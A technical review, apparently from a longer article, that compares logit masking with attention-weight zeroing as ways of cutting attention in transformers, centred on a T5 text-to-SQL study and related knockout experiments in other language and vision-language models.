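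Logit masking does better than weight zeroing only on names. On syntax tokens it does slightly worse. When the decoder can't read the question, syntax tokens score 0.8305 under logit masking and 0.8517 under weight zeroing. The scores are 0.9326 and 0.9543 when it can't read the structure, and 0.7676 and 0.8332 when it can't read the prefix.

### Cutting both routes from the question

The small losses from zeroing attention weights puzzled Shao and Nakashole. Column prediction scored 0.9071 after the encoder cut and 0.9063 after the decoder cut, but they had already found that blanking the question's embeddings lowered the score to 0.5663. If the question matters that much, blocking it with either cut should lower the score more.

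They suspected that the model could combine the question with the structure in two places. Column tokens can attend to the question in the encoder, or the decoder can attend to the question directly and determine which column fits. To test this, they cut both routes at once.

| Cut | Columns, weight zeroing | Columns, logit masking |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: structure reading question | 0.9071 | 0.6879 |
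| Decoder: reading question | 0.9063 | 0.9132 |
| Both together | 0.6414 | 0.2987 |

If the two separate losses added up, the joint cut would leave scores of about 0.82 under weight zeroing and 0.61 under logit masking, but the actual scores are much lower. We would expect the losses to add up if some columns depended on the encoder route and others on the decoder route. The extra loss suggests that for many columns either route was enough, so the damage appeared only when both were cut. Shao and Nakashole call this duplicative robustness, meaning that the model has learned the same capability in more than one place, and suggest that it might make it possible to compress the model.

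This resembles the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The evidence for it is robust here because the extra loss appears under both kinds of cut, whether or not the remaining weights grow.

A similar pattern shows up within the encoder. In a narrower set of cuts, Shao and Nakashole blocked the attention of only the column to be named, not of other structure tokens. The score was 0.8594 without the question and 0.9195 without the structure context. Without either, it was 0.6738, lower than the 0.79 or so predicted by adding the separate losses. They give only one series of scores for these cuts, so zeroing can't be compared with masking.

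Making both cuts also widens the gap between the methods, from 0.22 with only the encoder cut to 0.34, although masking in the decoder alone did no extra harm. The decoder's access to the question had probably made up for some of the damage that masking did to the column encodings. If so, the encoder result of 0.6879 understates that damage.

A score of 0.6414 is surprisingly high for a model that can't use the question by either direct route. Part of the reason may be the scoring method, which gives the decoder the correct query up to the word being tested. For example, one Spider query selects `template_type_code` and later groups by the same column. A decoder given the first mention has a good chance of predicting the second correctly without using the question.

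### Whole queries show larger losses

For a more practical test, the model wrote complete queries, which meant that it had to continue from its own earlier output. Shao and Nakashole scored these by exact match with the reference query and by execution match, which compares the results of running the two queries on the database. The uncut model got 0.6692 on exact match and 0.6809 on execution match. The execution scores after each cut were as follows, with weight zeroing first:

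| Cut | Low layers | Middle layers | High layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: structure reading question | 0.6789 / 0.6654 | 0.6344 / 0.5184 | 0.6141 / 0.4362 | 0.5387 / 0.2369 |
| Encoder: question reading structure | 0.6779 / 0.6721 | 0.6692 / 0.6586 | 0.6431 / 0.6412 | 0.6190 / 0.6103 |
| Decoder: reading question | 0.5406 / 0.4700 | 0.2950 / 0.2002 | 0.4255 / 0.3627 | 0.1015 / 0.0812 |
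| Decoder: reading structure | 0.3472 / 0.2679 | 0.3801 / 0.2128 | 0.0068 / 0.1044 | 0.0010 / 0.0638 |

The encoder result also holds when measured by execution score. When attention from the structure to the question is cut in every layer, the model loses 21% of its execution score under weight zeroing and 65% under logit masking. The gap between the two methods grows from the low layers to the high ones. There is again almost no gap when attention from the question to the structure is cut instead.

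The average probabilities understated the effect of some cuts. Shao and Nakashole call the effect of the encoder cut under weight zeroing negligible because columns still scored 0.9071, but the cut reduces the number of correct queries by about a fifth. The gap between the two measures is wider when the decoder is cut off from the question, where columns score 0.9063 but execution match falls to 0.1015. A query needs every column, table name and syntax token to be right, and an early mistake can cause later ones.

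Scoring whole queries also weakens the contrast between encoder and decoder. Masking cross-attention to the question does more damage than zeroing it in every layer range, and masking cross-attention to the structure does more damage in the low and middle layers. Masking the structure does better only in the high layers, by 0.1044 to 0.0068, and these layers drive the all-layer result. At that point, either method has ruined most of the queries.

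Shao and Nakashole also examined errors in samples of 50 queries. When they cut cross-attention to the question, the most common errors were missing or wrong aggregation functions such as `avg` (31 cases) and missing or wrong conditions or orderings (21). When they cut cross-attention to the structure, 46 queries contained invented column or table names. So the decoder seems to rely on the question mainly for what the query should do, and on the structure for the names to use.

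### What the comparison leaves open

Shao and Nakashole attribute the encoder gap to blocking, the idea that high attention to one source also keeps other sources from contributing. Their tables show where masking and zeroing differ, but the study's design limits how far those differences generalise.

The most obvious gap is decoder self-attention, where they used only weight zeroing. They blocked every source at once, which sets the attention layer's output to zero. Execution match fell to 0.0329 when they did this in the low layers, 0.0841 in the middle layers, 0.2157 in the high layers and zero in all layers. After cuts in the low layers, the model often left brackets or quotation marks unpaired. After cuts in the high layers, it sometimes replaced SQL with English, writing `year prior 1980` for `year < 1980`. Logit masking has no direct counterpart to this cut, because masking every source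 would leave none to receive the attention. They could have masked only the earlier output tokens, which would have sent the attention to the current token and any prefix, but they report no such test.

The cuts to the full attention matrix are hard to interpret, because Shao and Nakashole don't specify how they masked every source at once. In the encoder, these cuts left column scores of 0.2101 under weight zeroing and 0.1502 under logit masking. In decoder cross-attention, the scores were 0.1316 and 0.0597. Because the scores differ, masking can't have set every head's output to zero, as weight zeroing does. The code would show what it did instead, but the conference's record of the paper has only a PDF and a video, and Shao's website lists the paper without mentioning any code. It is safer to leave these rows out of any argument about the difference between the two cuts.

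The token-level scores have their own bias. They include only items that the uncut model got right, so they don't count mistakes that a cut corrects. When Shao and Nakashole blanked the embeddings of the structure context, the model got 103 columns wrong that it had previously got right, but also got 66 right that it had previously got wrong. The whole-query scores don't have this bias, so their agreement with the main encoder result is more valuable.

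These results come from one model and one dataset. Shao and Nakashole leave decoder-only models, larger models and other kinds of structured data to future work. No one appears to have published the same comparison on another model since. The closest later work, *TinySQL* by Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, trains models of 33 million to 1 billion parameters to write SQL from simple synthetic questions. It studies them with other tools, including edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between a model's components affects its output.

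## Does the larger loss under logit masking show blocking?

The larger loss is only partial evidence of blocking. It shows that giving more weight to the remaining sources did harm in the T5 encoder, but other explanations also predict a larger loss, so it doesn't establish that the model uses high attention to the question to keep weight off those sources.

Shao and Nakashole argue for blocking in a short appendix. Their evidence is that column scores drop much more under masking than under zeroing when the structure can't attend to the question. They conclude that moving a column's attention to sections it had attended to less can severely hurt performance. They think a high weight on one section passes on that section's information and also keeps other sections from passing on theirs. They claim this only for encoder self-attention, since masking in the decoder often did less damage than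 zeroing. They also cite a correlation between a column's attention weights and whether the column belongs in the SQL query.

### Arithmetical and functional blocking

Arithmetical blocking follows from the attention weights summing to one. If the question gets 0.73 of a column's attention, all the other tokens together get 0.27, whatever the tokens mean. This is true of every standard softmax head, in both the encoder and the decoder, and doesn't need experimental confirmation.

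The other weights grow in exact proportion only if their logits stay the same, and in practice those logits may change too. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered the most-attended region of an image and found a correlation of only 0.409 between the predicted and actual changes in attention elsewhere.

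Functional blocking means that some source would push the column's vector in a harmful direction if it got more weight, and that high attention to the question prevents this. This can vary from head to head. Functional blocking would produce a larger loss under masking, but so would some other mechanisms that don't involve suppressing a harmful source.

### The best case for functional blocking

Zeroing the structure's attention to the question lowers the column score by 0.08 from its uncut value of about 0.99, and masking it lowers the score by 0.30, so nearly three-quarters of the loss under masking appears only when the contributions of the remaining sources grow. This subtraction assumes that the harm from losing the question's contribution and the harm from enlarging the others add up, which they may not. An enlarged contribution from other columns might do no damage if the question's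 contribution were there to outweigh it. Even then, the growth would be a necessary part of the damage.

There is also evidence that other tables and columns can mislead the model. When Shao and Nakashole blanked the structure context, the model got 123 table names wrong that it had previously got right, but also got 105 right that it had got wrong. They interpret this as two effects, a loss of information and the removal of a distraction. If the context is sometimes a distraction, a head that keeps attention away from it could be useful.

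Head 8 in layer 23, the last layer of the encoder, shows how this might work. Columns that belong in the query (relevant columns) attend mostly to the question there, and irrelevant columns attend mostly to the structure context. Masking the question divides each remaining weight of a relevant column by 0.27:

| Source | Relevant column | Relevant column, question masked | Irrelevant column |
|---|---|---|---|
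| Question | 0.73 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Structure context | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Prefix vector 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The column itself | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Other tokens | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

After masking, the relevant column gives the context 0.17/0.27 = 0.63 of its attention, almost the same share as an irrelevant column does. If the decoder relies on this head's output to tell which columns are relevant, masking would make a relevant column look irrelevant. Zeroing the question's weight would avoid this by leaving the context at 0.17. The masked column still differs from an irrelevant one, though, because it gives far less attention to prefix vector 8 and more to the other tokens.

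This calculation is only illustrative because it uses average weights. Suppose one column gives the question 0.96 and the context 0.02, and another gives them 0.50 and 0.32. The averages are again 0.73 and 0.17, but masking raises the context's share to 0.50 in the first column and 0.64 in the second, an average of 0.57 rather than 0.63. The published averages also come from the uncut model and cover only the first token of each column. When Shao and Nakashole cut all 24 layers, the vectors that reached layer 23 had already changed.

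Head 10 of layer 1 gives a reason for caution, because a relevant column can evidently take on an irrelevant column's attention pattern there without much harm to the final answer. In this head, a relevant column gives 0.41 of its attention to the question, 0.28 to itself and 0.30 to the context. Masking the question would raise the last two to 0.47 and 0.51, close to the 0.50 and 0.47 of an irrelevant column. The match is better than in head 8, yet masking the question throughout the low layers still left a column score of 0.9847. Higher layers could still attend to the question and may have compensated.

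### What the relevance classifier can and cannot support

Shao and Nakashole also trained a logistic regression to identify relevant columns from attention weights alone. They used weights from the combinations of layer, head and input section where relevant and irrelevant columns clearly differed. They compared the regression with the full model, counting a column as predicted relevant if it appeared in the model's SQL, and with simple rules such as choosing columns whose exact names appear in the question.

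| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.8669 | 0.8535 | 0.8602 |
| Full model | 0.9316 | 0.8994 | 0.9152 |
| Name-matching rules | 0.8616 | 0.4634 | 0.6026 |

F1 combines precision (the share of chosen columns that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant columns the method finds). It is more informative than accuracy here because fewer than 10% of columns are relevant, so a classifier that rejected every column would be over 90% accurate.

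The attention weights clearly track relevance, but Shao and Nakashole overstate this result when they say it verifies the blocking effect. The classifier takes the weights as input, while later layers of the model receive only the head outputs. A layer also computes its weights from vectors that may already encode a column's relevance, in which case high attention to the question would be a result of that information and not its source.

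Even if attention to the question is how a column becomes marked as relevant, that would only show transmission. A head with a weight of 0.73 on the question copies a lot of the question into the column, and that copying could be all that matters. To test whether the low weight on the context also matters, researchers would have to change that weight and measure the effect on the answer.

### Other explanations for the larger loss

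Masking might do more damage because it makes head outputs longer, because it creates activations unlike those in training, or because errors build up from layer to layer. The encoder's prefix cuts and the decoder's reversed pattern help test these explanations. The table shows how much lower the column score was under masking than under zeroing, so a negative number means masking did less damage.

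| Link removed | Low layers | High layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: structure reading question | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.219 |
| Encoder: structure reading prefix | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Encoder: question and structure reading prefix | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Encoder: structure reading structure | 0.272 | 0.074 | 0.061 |
| Decoder: reading structure | 0.068 | −0.147 | −0.109 |

The prefix results count against the idea that masking causes a larger loss than zeroing simply because it makes head outputs longer. Within one head, the two methods give outputs that differ only in length. If the extra length did the damage whatever the output contained, the gap between the methods should be wider when the source being cut off gets more attention. In layer 23, relevant columns give the prefix an average of 28% of their attention across the 16 heads, and the question only 7%. Head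 8 is the only head where the question gets more than the prefix. Masking the question would multiply the length of that head's remaining output by 3.7, and that of every other head's by at most 1.11. Masking the prefix would multiply the length by 2.6 in two heads and by 1.4 to 1.9 in another six. Yet the gap in the high layers is almost three times as wide for the question as for the prefix.

The decoder results are also hard to explain by length alone, since longer outputs did better there. The decoder might need outputs of roughly normal length, which masking might restore, but that would make the encoder results hard to explain.

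Results from other models confirm that longer outputs can help. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the highest-weighted tokens in every head and measured how many a model needed to stay within 5% of its normal prediction loss. Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens when the kept weights were unchanged and only 7 when they were renormalised to sum to one. But Mistral-7B needed more tokens with renormalisation (11) than without it (9) when the researchers ranked tokens by weight times value length and widened the tolerance to 10%. That difference is small, and the two runs may not have used the same texts.

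Mudarisov and colleagues also derive when each edit changes a head's output more. In the notation used earlier, masking makes the smaller change when

$$\lVert \bar v_B - \bar v_R \rVert < \lVert \bar v_B \rVert$$

that is, when the blocked and remaining sources have enough in common. If all the value vectors share a component, zeroing removes part of it and masking keeps it. This might explain the decoder result, if the encoder's final vectors for the question and the structure share a component that the decoder needs. Shao and Nakashole report no value vectors, so the idea is untested.

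The size of the change in a layer's output doesn't reliably predict the effect on the final output either. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot. They compared masking the start token of its input with setting that token's value vector to zero. Masking changed the attention layer's output more, by 5.67 on average against 2.96, but changed the robot's planned actions much less, with a median deviation of 0.036 against 0.238.

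Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common types of intervention and found that all three produced activations outside the model's normal range. None was an attention cut, but the same concern applies to attention cuts. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, in which case the result is little evidence of how the model normally works.

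This explanation can fit almost any result. Masking and zeroing both put a head in an unusual state, so the explanation can account for a larger loss under masking in the encoder and a larger loss under zeroing in the decoder, without predicting either. It also conflicts with the proposed explanation for head 8, in which masking would do harm because the new pattern resembles one that the model often produces for irrelevant columns.

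Measuring how far an activation lies from normal ones may not settle the matter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on ordinary prompts, then looked for interventions that produced the expected answer through those pathways. On a test with gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than chance at identifying these interventions, scoring 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

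A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range. A similar test could mask the question in T5 and then limit later neurons to their normal ranges. If T5's score recovered, unusual activity would be a likely cause of the loss.

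Each layer receives the altered output of the one before, so small errors could build up over 24 layers. The question cut fits this explanation well, since its gap is 0.008 in the low layers and 0.127 in the high layers, but 0.219 when the cut covers both, which is more than the sum. The prefix cuts don't fit, because their gaps shrink when they extend from the high layers to all layers, from 0.045 to 0.014 for the structure alone and from 0.088 to 0.002 for the question and structure together. In the decoder, which also has 24 layers, masking the structure comes out ahead. Accumulation can widen a difference between the two cuts, but it doesn't determine which cut does more damage.

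Functional blocking must also fit these results. The gap vanishes in the prefix cuts, so high attention to a source does not always block something harmful. Masking the prefix gives more weight to both the question and the context, and the benefit of one may offset the harm of the other. The gap reverses in the decoder, so suppression there either serves no purpose or keeps out sources that would be useful substitutes. Shao and Nakashole avoid this problem by limiting the blocking effect to the encoder, but they drew that limit from the same results, so those results can't also be evidence for it.

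A combination of the rival explanations could account for the whole pattern, though none does alone. It is still a reasonable hypothesis that the question functionally blocks the structure context in the high encoder layers, where the gap for that link is widest.

### Experiments that could decide

Shao and Nakashole don't report any of the following tests, all of which are possible on the same model.

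The most direct test would keep the question and enlarge the other sources. In head 8, the question's weight would stay at 0.73 while the other weights grew 3.7 times, as they do under masking. If the score stayed near 0.99, the growth would be harmless as long as the question was present. If the score fell sharply, the cause could be either the extra context or the longer output. To separate these, researchers could scale up the head's whole original output, including the question's part, to the same length. Scaling doesn't change the mixture of sources, so any damage would have to come from length.

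A complementary test would remove the question's information but keep the suppression. Researchers could replace the question's value vectors with their average over many questions and leave all the attention weights unchanged, so the context would keep its weight of 0.17. If the blocking is functional, the loss should be small, similar to the loss from weight zeroing.

Zheng and colleagues used a version of this edit on their robot model, giving each replacement value a direction taken from another scene and the length of the original value. Replacing two planned actions that the robot was about to carry out lowered its success rate by 28.4 percentage points. Replacing the first and last planned actions lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on the scene. The edit can therefore show which sources' content matters more, without any renormalisation.

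Sending the removed attention to a null source, one that contributes nothing, sounds like another new test. But if the null source has a value of zero, the head output is

$$m \cdot 0 + (1-m)\,\bar v_R = y_i^{W}$$

which is exactly the result of weight zeroing. A more informative version would use a source that the model already treats as nearly empty. *How Language Models Process Negation* comes close to this: *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a cut that leaves each token only itself and the first token to attend to. The first token often receives a large share of attention whatever its content, and the researchers chose this cut to keep the model working in a fairly normal way. Some newer models have a null source built in. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, Wang found that it takes 48% of the attention in layers that read only nearby tokens and 34% in layers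 that read the full text. Masking a logit in such a model would send part of the freed attention to the null source.

Researchers could test which source does the harm by masking the question and also setting the context's value vectors to zero. If the enlarged context is responsible, the score should rise. This edit also removes the 0.17 that the context normally supplies, so it needs a comparison run that zeroes both the question's weights and the context's values. A cleaner variant would hold the context's contribution at its usual level and let only the other sources grow.

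Reducing attention by degrees would help to separate functional blocking from the effects of an extreme edit. Adding $\ln f$ to the question's logits, with $f$ falling from 1 towards 0, gives these average weights in head 8:

| $f$ | Question | Structure context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

A steady decline in the score, starting at mild settings, would suggest that the balance between question and context matters in ordinary use. A sudden drop near zero would suggest that the cause is unusual activations or the complete loss of the question. Zheng and colleagues similarly scaled the start token's value to half and then to zero. The robot's successes rose from 114 of 250 to 128 at half and 129 at zero, so almost all of the gain had come by the half setting.

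All of these tests would be easiest to interpret in a single layer. Shao and Nakashole cut attention in at least 12 layers at a time, so errors could build up from one layer to the next. Layer 23 is the best place to start because no later encoder layer can amplify or correct the resulting errors. Cutting only head 8 would directly test whether extra attention to the context makes a relevant column look irrelevant.

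## What have attention cuts in other language models found?

Researchers have used attention cuts to trace how facts, irrelevant images, prompt instructions and reasoning steps affect a model's answer. Most of these studies cut attention by masking logits, which also increases the weights on the remaining sources. A change in the answer can therefore come from the loss of the masked source, from the extra weight on the others, or from both.

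### Factual recall and the first knockouts

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how decoder-only models recall facts. The idea comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and see what changes. Each test sentence gives a subject and a relation but omits the answer. For "Beats Music is owned by", the model should predict "Apple". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that position through attention.

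The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence that it completes correctly, and record the probability of its prediction.
2. Pick a group of tokens, such as the subject, and a window of neighbouring layers.
3. In every head in those layers, set the logits from the last position to that group to minus infinity.
4. Rerun the model, measure the relative change in the probability, and repeat with the window centred on another layer.

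Geva and colleagues describe the cut as "zeroing-out" attention edges, but their formula adds minus infinity to the logits, so it is logit masking.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on 1,209 sentences, and across windows of five layers in GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on 1,199 sentences. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position first takes in the relation and then uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

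Some of the 60% could arise because masking enlarges the remaining attention weights. The heads that extract the answer probably attend strongly to the subject, so masking it would distort the most important heads the most. When the subject opens the sentence, as "Beats Music" does, masking it may also remove an attention sink, because the first token often takes a large share of attention whatever its content.

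Other evidence from the same models supports the simpler explanation, that the prediction got worse because the subject's information was missing. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a list of its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items. In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of these were related to the subject. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, they included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". So the subject's position held a lot of relevant information in the layers where the cut harmed the prediction most.

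Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that information may have crossed in earlier layers, which is known as leakage. For example, cutting layers 20 to 28 doesn't undo what the last position read in layers 1 to 19, or stop it from reading other tokens that picked up the subject's information before the cut. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a link carried nothing. A large loss is more informative, because it means the leaked information was not enough to prevent it. Cutting a window of layers instead of one reduces leakage, but a wider window makes it harder to tell which layer mattered.

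### What a loss or a gain can mean

The same result supports different conclusions depending on the cut:

| Result | After weight zeroing | After logit masking |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gets worse | The source's content was useful | The source's content was useful, or extra weight on the other sources did harm, or both |
| The answer gets better | The source's content did harm | The source's content did harm, or the other sources had too little weight, or both |

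The table leaves out damage from unusual activations and any changes to attention in later layers, but it still shows why a gain isn't necessarily evidence of suppression. If one source suppresses another, cutting the first should improve the answer by giving the other more weight. Weight zeroing removes the first source's content without directly giving the other more weight. Logit masking removes the content and also shifts weight to the other source. The best evidence of suppression would be a larger gain under masking than under zeroing.

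In an informal 2023 experiment, zeroing some attention weights improved GPT-2 small's answer to a prompt. The experimenters had the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and measured how strongly it preferred "Mary" to "John". They zeroed the attention weights between one pair of tokens at a time. Cutting the last token off from the first "John" strengthened the preference for "Mary". The cut didn't directly enlarge any other weight, so this link had probably been copying the wrong name.

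The experiment also showed the weakness of zeroing, which marked some links as important even though they have no obvious role in the task, such as the one from "When" to "and". That link no longer stood out when the experimenters instead replaced what each link delivered with what it delivered in a prompt with different names. The "and" is only the third token, so zeroing its attention to "When" may have left it with too little input.

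### Factual recall in several languages

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied Geva and colleagues' method to Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 prompts about the same facts in six languages. They cut attention in six layers at a time, about a fifth of the model. Blocking attention to the subject or the relation in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops, and the pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts.

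Lu and colleagues marked the relation words by hand, such as "religion" in "The official religion in Thailand is", and blocked only those. Geva and colleagues had treated every token outside the subject, except the last, as part of the relation. Masking fewer tokens removes less attention mass, so the remaining weights grow less and the drop is more likely to come from blocking the relation itself. But Lu and colleagues show the drops only in a graph and don't separate the effect of blocking the relation from the effect of increasing the remaining weights.

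Recall doesn't work equally well in every language, even though the layers match. At layer 16, the relation word was the top-ranked item at the last position for 43% of English prompts and 33% of the others, and the model answered only 21% of non-English prompts correctly. The knockout indicates where information crosses, while these figures suggest that less of it crosses, or that the model uses less of it, when the prompt isn't in English.

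*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also uses knockout and reports the average relative change in the probability of the original prediction:

$$\frac{\tilde P(o) - P(o)}{P(o)}$$

Here $o$ is the token the model predicted without the cut, and $P(o)$ and $\tilde P(o)$ are its probabilities before and after the cut. Gains can cancel losses when this measure is averaged. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, but a rise from 0.05 to 0.20 is a 300% gain, which offsets three falls to zero. The study also found that MLPs play a prominent part in producing the answer in two multilingual decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM. An attention cut can show that the MLPs need information from another token, but not how they use it.

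### Cuts that restore correct answers

The clearest gains come from *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, multiple-choice questions about a single image, then added five images unrelated to the question. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the answer options. By this measure, the added images reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.7% to 51.4%. The model could usually identify the relevant image, but naming that image in the prompt didn't improve accuracy, which was 45.6%.

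To find out how the distractors caused wrong answers, Huynh and colleagues masked attention logits in the model's middle layers (9 to 17, counting from 0). They tested each cut on 2,323 examples where the distractors had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, and on 4,118 where the answer had stayed right.

| Link removed | Wrong answers restored | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Text reading distractors | 47% | 5% |
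| All other tokens reading distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Answer position reading distractors | 3% | 2% |
| Each image reading everything before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking attention from the text tokens to the distractors restored about 1,100 correct answers and made about 200 others wrong. Blocking it only from the answer position had almost no effect. The distractors' information evidently reaches the answer through other text tokens, including the question, so blocking attention from the answer position alone doesn't stop it.

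The 47% could come from removing the distractors' content or from giving the relevant image more attention. Huynh and colleagues' attention measurements make the first explanation more likely. Only 10% to 15% of the question tokens' attention went to images. With five distractors, the relevant image received 23% to 39% of that, so the distractors received roughly 6% to 12% of all attention. Masking them would multiply the other weights by only 1.07 to 1.13.

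If a question token gives 12% of its attention to images and the relevant image gets 30% of that, masking the distractors raises the relevant image's share of total attention from 3.6% to 3.9%. With a single distractor, it would have about 7%. The cut therefore restores little of the relevant image's lost attention in the first masked layer, although later layers could restore more. These are averages, and some heads may give the distractors a much larger share. Still, the gain seems to come more from removing misleading content than from restoring attention to the relevant image.

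A control experiment by Huynh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, average accuracy across the rotations fell by 2.4 points, compared with 13.1 for real distractors. Black images take up as many tokens as real ones, so the extra tokens alone explain only a small part of the loss. This doesn't rule out competition for attention, because black images may receive less attention than real ones.

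The effect also depended on which layers were cut. Blocking the text's access to distractors corrected 19% of the wrong answers when applied in the early layers, 47% in the middle layers and 7% in the late layers. Blocking it in every layer corrected 57%, less than the 73% total for the three separate cuts, so either an early or a middle cut must have been enough on its own for some examples.

Blocking all other tokens from attending to the distractors in every layer corrected 76% of the failures. This cut keeps the distractors' content from reaching the answer, so the other 24% must have another cause. The distractors still change the positions of other tokens and add separators between images, either of which might confuse the model.

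The cut between images is harder to interpret than the text cut. Huynh and colleagues compared the two to argue that information passing between images is not the main problem. But the image cut stops every image, even the relevant one, from attending to anything before it. That includes the first token of the prompt, which they identify as an attention sink, so masking it could greatly increase the remaining weights. The text cut leaves the sink in place. The image cut broke 57% of correct answers, but losing the sink may have caused some of those failures, so they can't all count as evidence that images need to exchange information.

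### Cutting off parts of a prompt

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, also attribute gains to the removal of a competing signal, but on much weaker evidence. In their puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule that the model must apply to a new grid. They divided one prompt into system instructions, demonstrations and the test grid, and masked attention to one part at a time in windows of five layers.

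They measured the change in the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens, as a percentage of its original size:

$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_0}{|\bar\ell_0|} \times 100$$

Here $\bar\ell_0$ is the average before the cut and $\bar\ell_m$ the average after it. A positive number means the cut made the correct answer more likely. The size depends heavily on the starting point. A rise of 0.1 counts as 50% from −0.2 but 5% from −2, so Nishat and colleagues warn against comparing sizes between models.

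In Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder-only model, cutting attention to the demonstrations helped in the early layers but hurt after about layer 13. In a larger Qwen model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, cutting attention to the system instructions in layers 5 to 9 made the correct answer far less likely, but doing so in layers 10 to 18 made it more likely. In T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder model, cutting the decoder's cross-attention to the demonstrations hurt from about layer 3 to layer 17.

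Nishat and colleagues say they masked attention edges but don't specify whether they did so before or after the softmax. If they zeroed weights, the early gain in Qwen3 would suggest that the demonstrations were contributing something harmful then. If they masked logits, the demonstrations might have been harmless, and the gain could have come from extra attention to the test grid. Only the second case would be evidence of suppression, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

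Cutting attention to the system instructions has the same problem as the cut between images. The instructions come first in the prompt, so they probably include an attention sink. The collapse in layers 5 to 9 could therefore come mostly from the growth of the other attention weights rather than from the loss of the instructions' content.

Another weakness of the comparison between models is that Nishat and colleagues cut attention only from the final position in the decoder-only models, but from every decoder position in T5Gemma's cross-attention. This broader cut may partly explain the more consistent losses in T5Gemma. Nishat and colleagues present all these results as exploratory and don't claim to have found a general mechanism, which seems right for a single selected prompt.

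### Masking steps of written reasoning

Some researchers use cuts to estimate which steps in a model's written reasoning affect the later ones. Wei and colleagues masked one step at a time in a single layer, renormalised the remaining weights, and passed the result through a shortened version of the rest of the model. They wanted an alternative that takes less compute than their main method, AttriCoT, which deletes steps from the text and reruns the whole model.

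To compare the methods, they had each one rank the earlier steps by importance, then deleted up to 20% of those steps, starting at the top of the ranking, and measured how much less likely the later step became. A good ranking should make that likelihood fall quickly. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, attention masking's score was only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's across four models, even with the best choice of layer and of shortened model.

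The low scores are weak evidence about whether renormalisation is a good idea. When attention is cut in one layer, every other layer can still carry the same information, and later steps may already contain it. The shortened model also leaves out most of the calculation that normally follows the cut. The test itself favours AttriCoT, because both delete steps from the text.

Masking the logits in every layer comes much closer to deleting a sentence. If no later token can attend to the sentence in any layer, it can't affect the later text, so the result is the same as deletion except that the later tokens keep their original positions. Zeroing the weights doesn't achieve this, because the sentence's keys still affect how much weight the other tokens receive. Masking is therefore the better way to test what the model would have done without the sentence.

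In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a cut of this kind to decide which parameters to remove from reasoning models. They changed the attention mask so that later tokens couldn't attend to a chosen sentence. Attention masks normally act before the softmax, so this cut presumably renormalises the remaining weights. They scored each sentence by how far the cut moved the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

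KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a cut helped or hurt. If the correct next word starts with a probability of 0.5 and there is only one alternative, a rise to 0.9 and a fall to 0.1 both give a divergence of about 0.51. Nguyen and colleagues give more importance to sentences with high divergence scores in reasoning that reached the right answer, but some of those sentences may have been distractions that made that answer less likely.

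### No side-by-side comparison in decoder-only models

No published study appears to have made both cuts on the same links between chosen groups of tokens in a decoder-only language model. Geva and colleagues come close in one paper, where they mask logits and also set the whole attention output at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. But they used the second edit to study how the model builds up information about the subject, so its results can't be compared with the drops in prediction from masking logits.

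Mudarisov and colleagues compared dropping tokens with and without renormalisation in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, both decoder-only models, but they dropped the lowest-weighted tokens in each head, regardless of position, rather than cutting chosen links. Zheng and colleagues compared masking a token with zeroing its value, which is equivalent to zeroing the attention weights on it, but only for the start token in a robot-control model.

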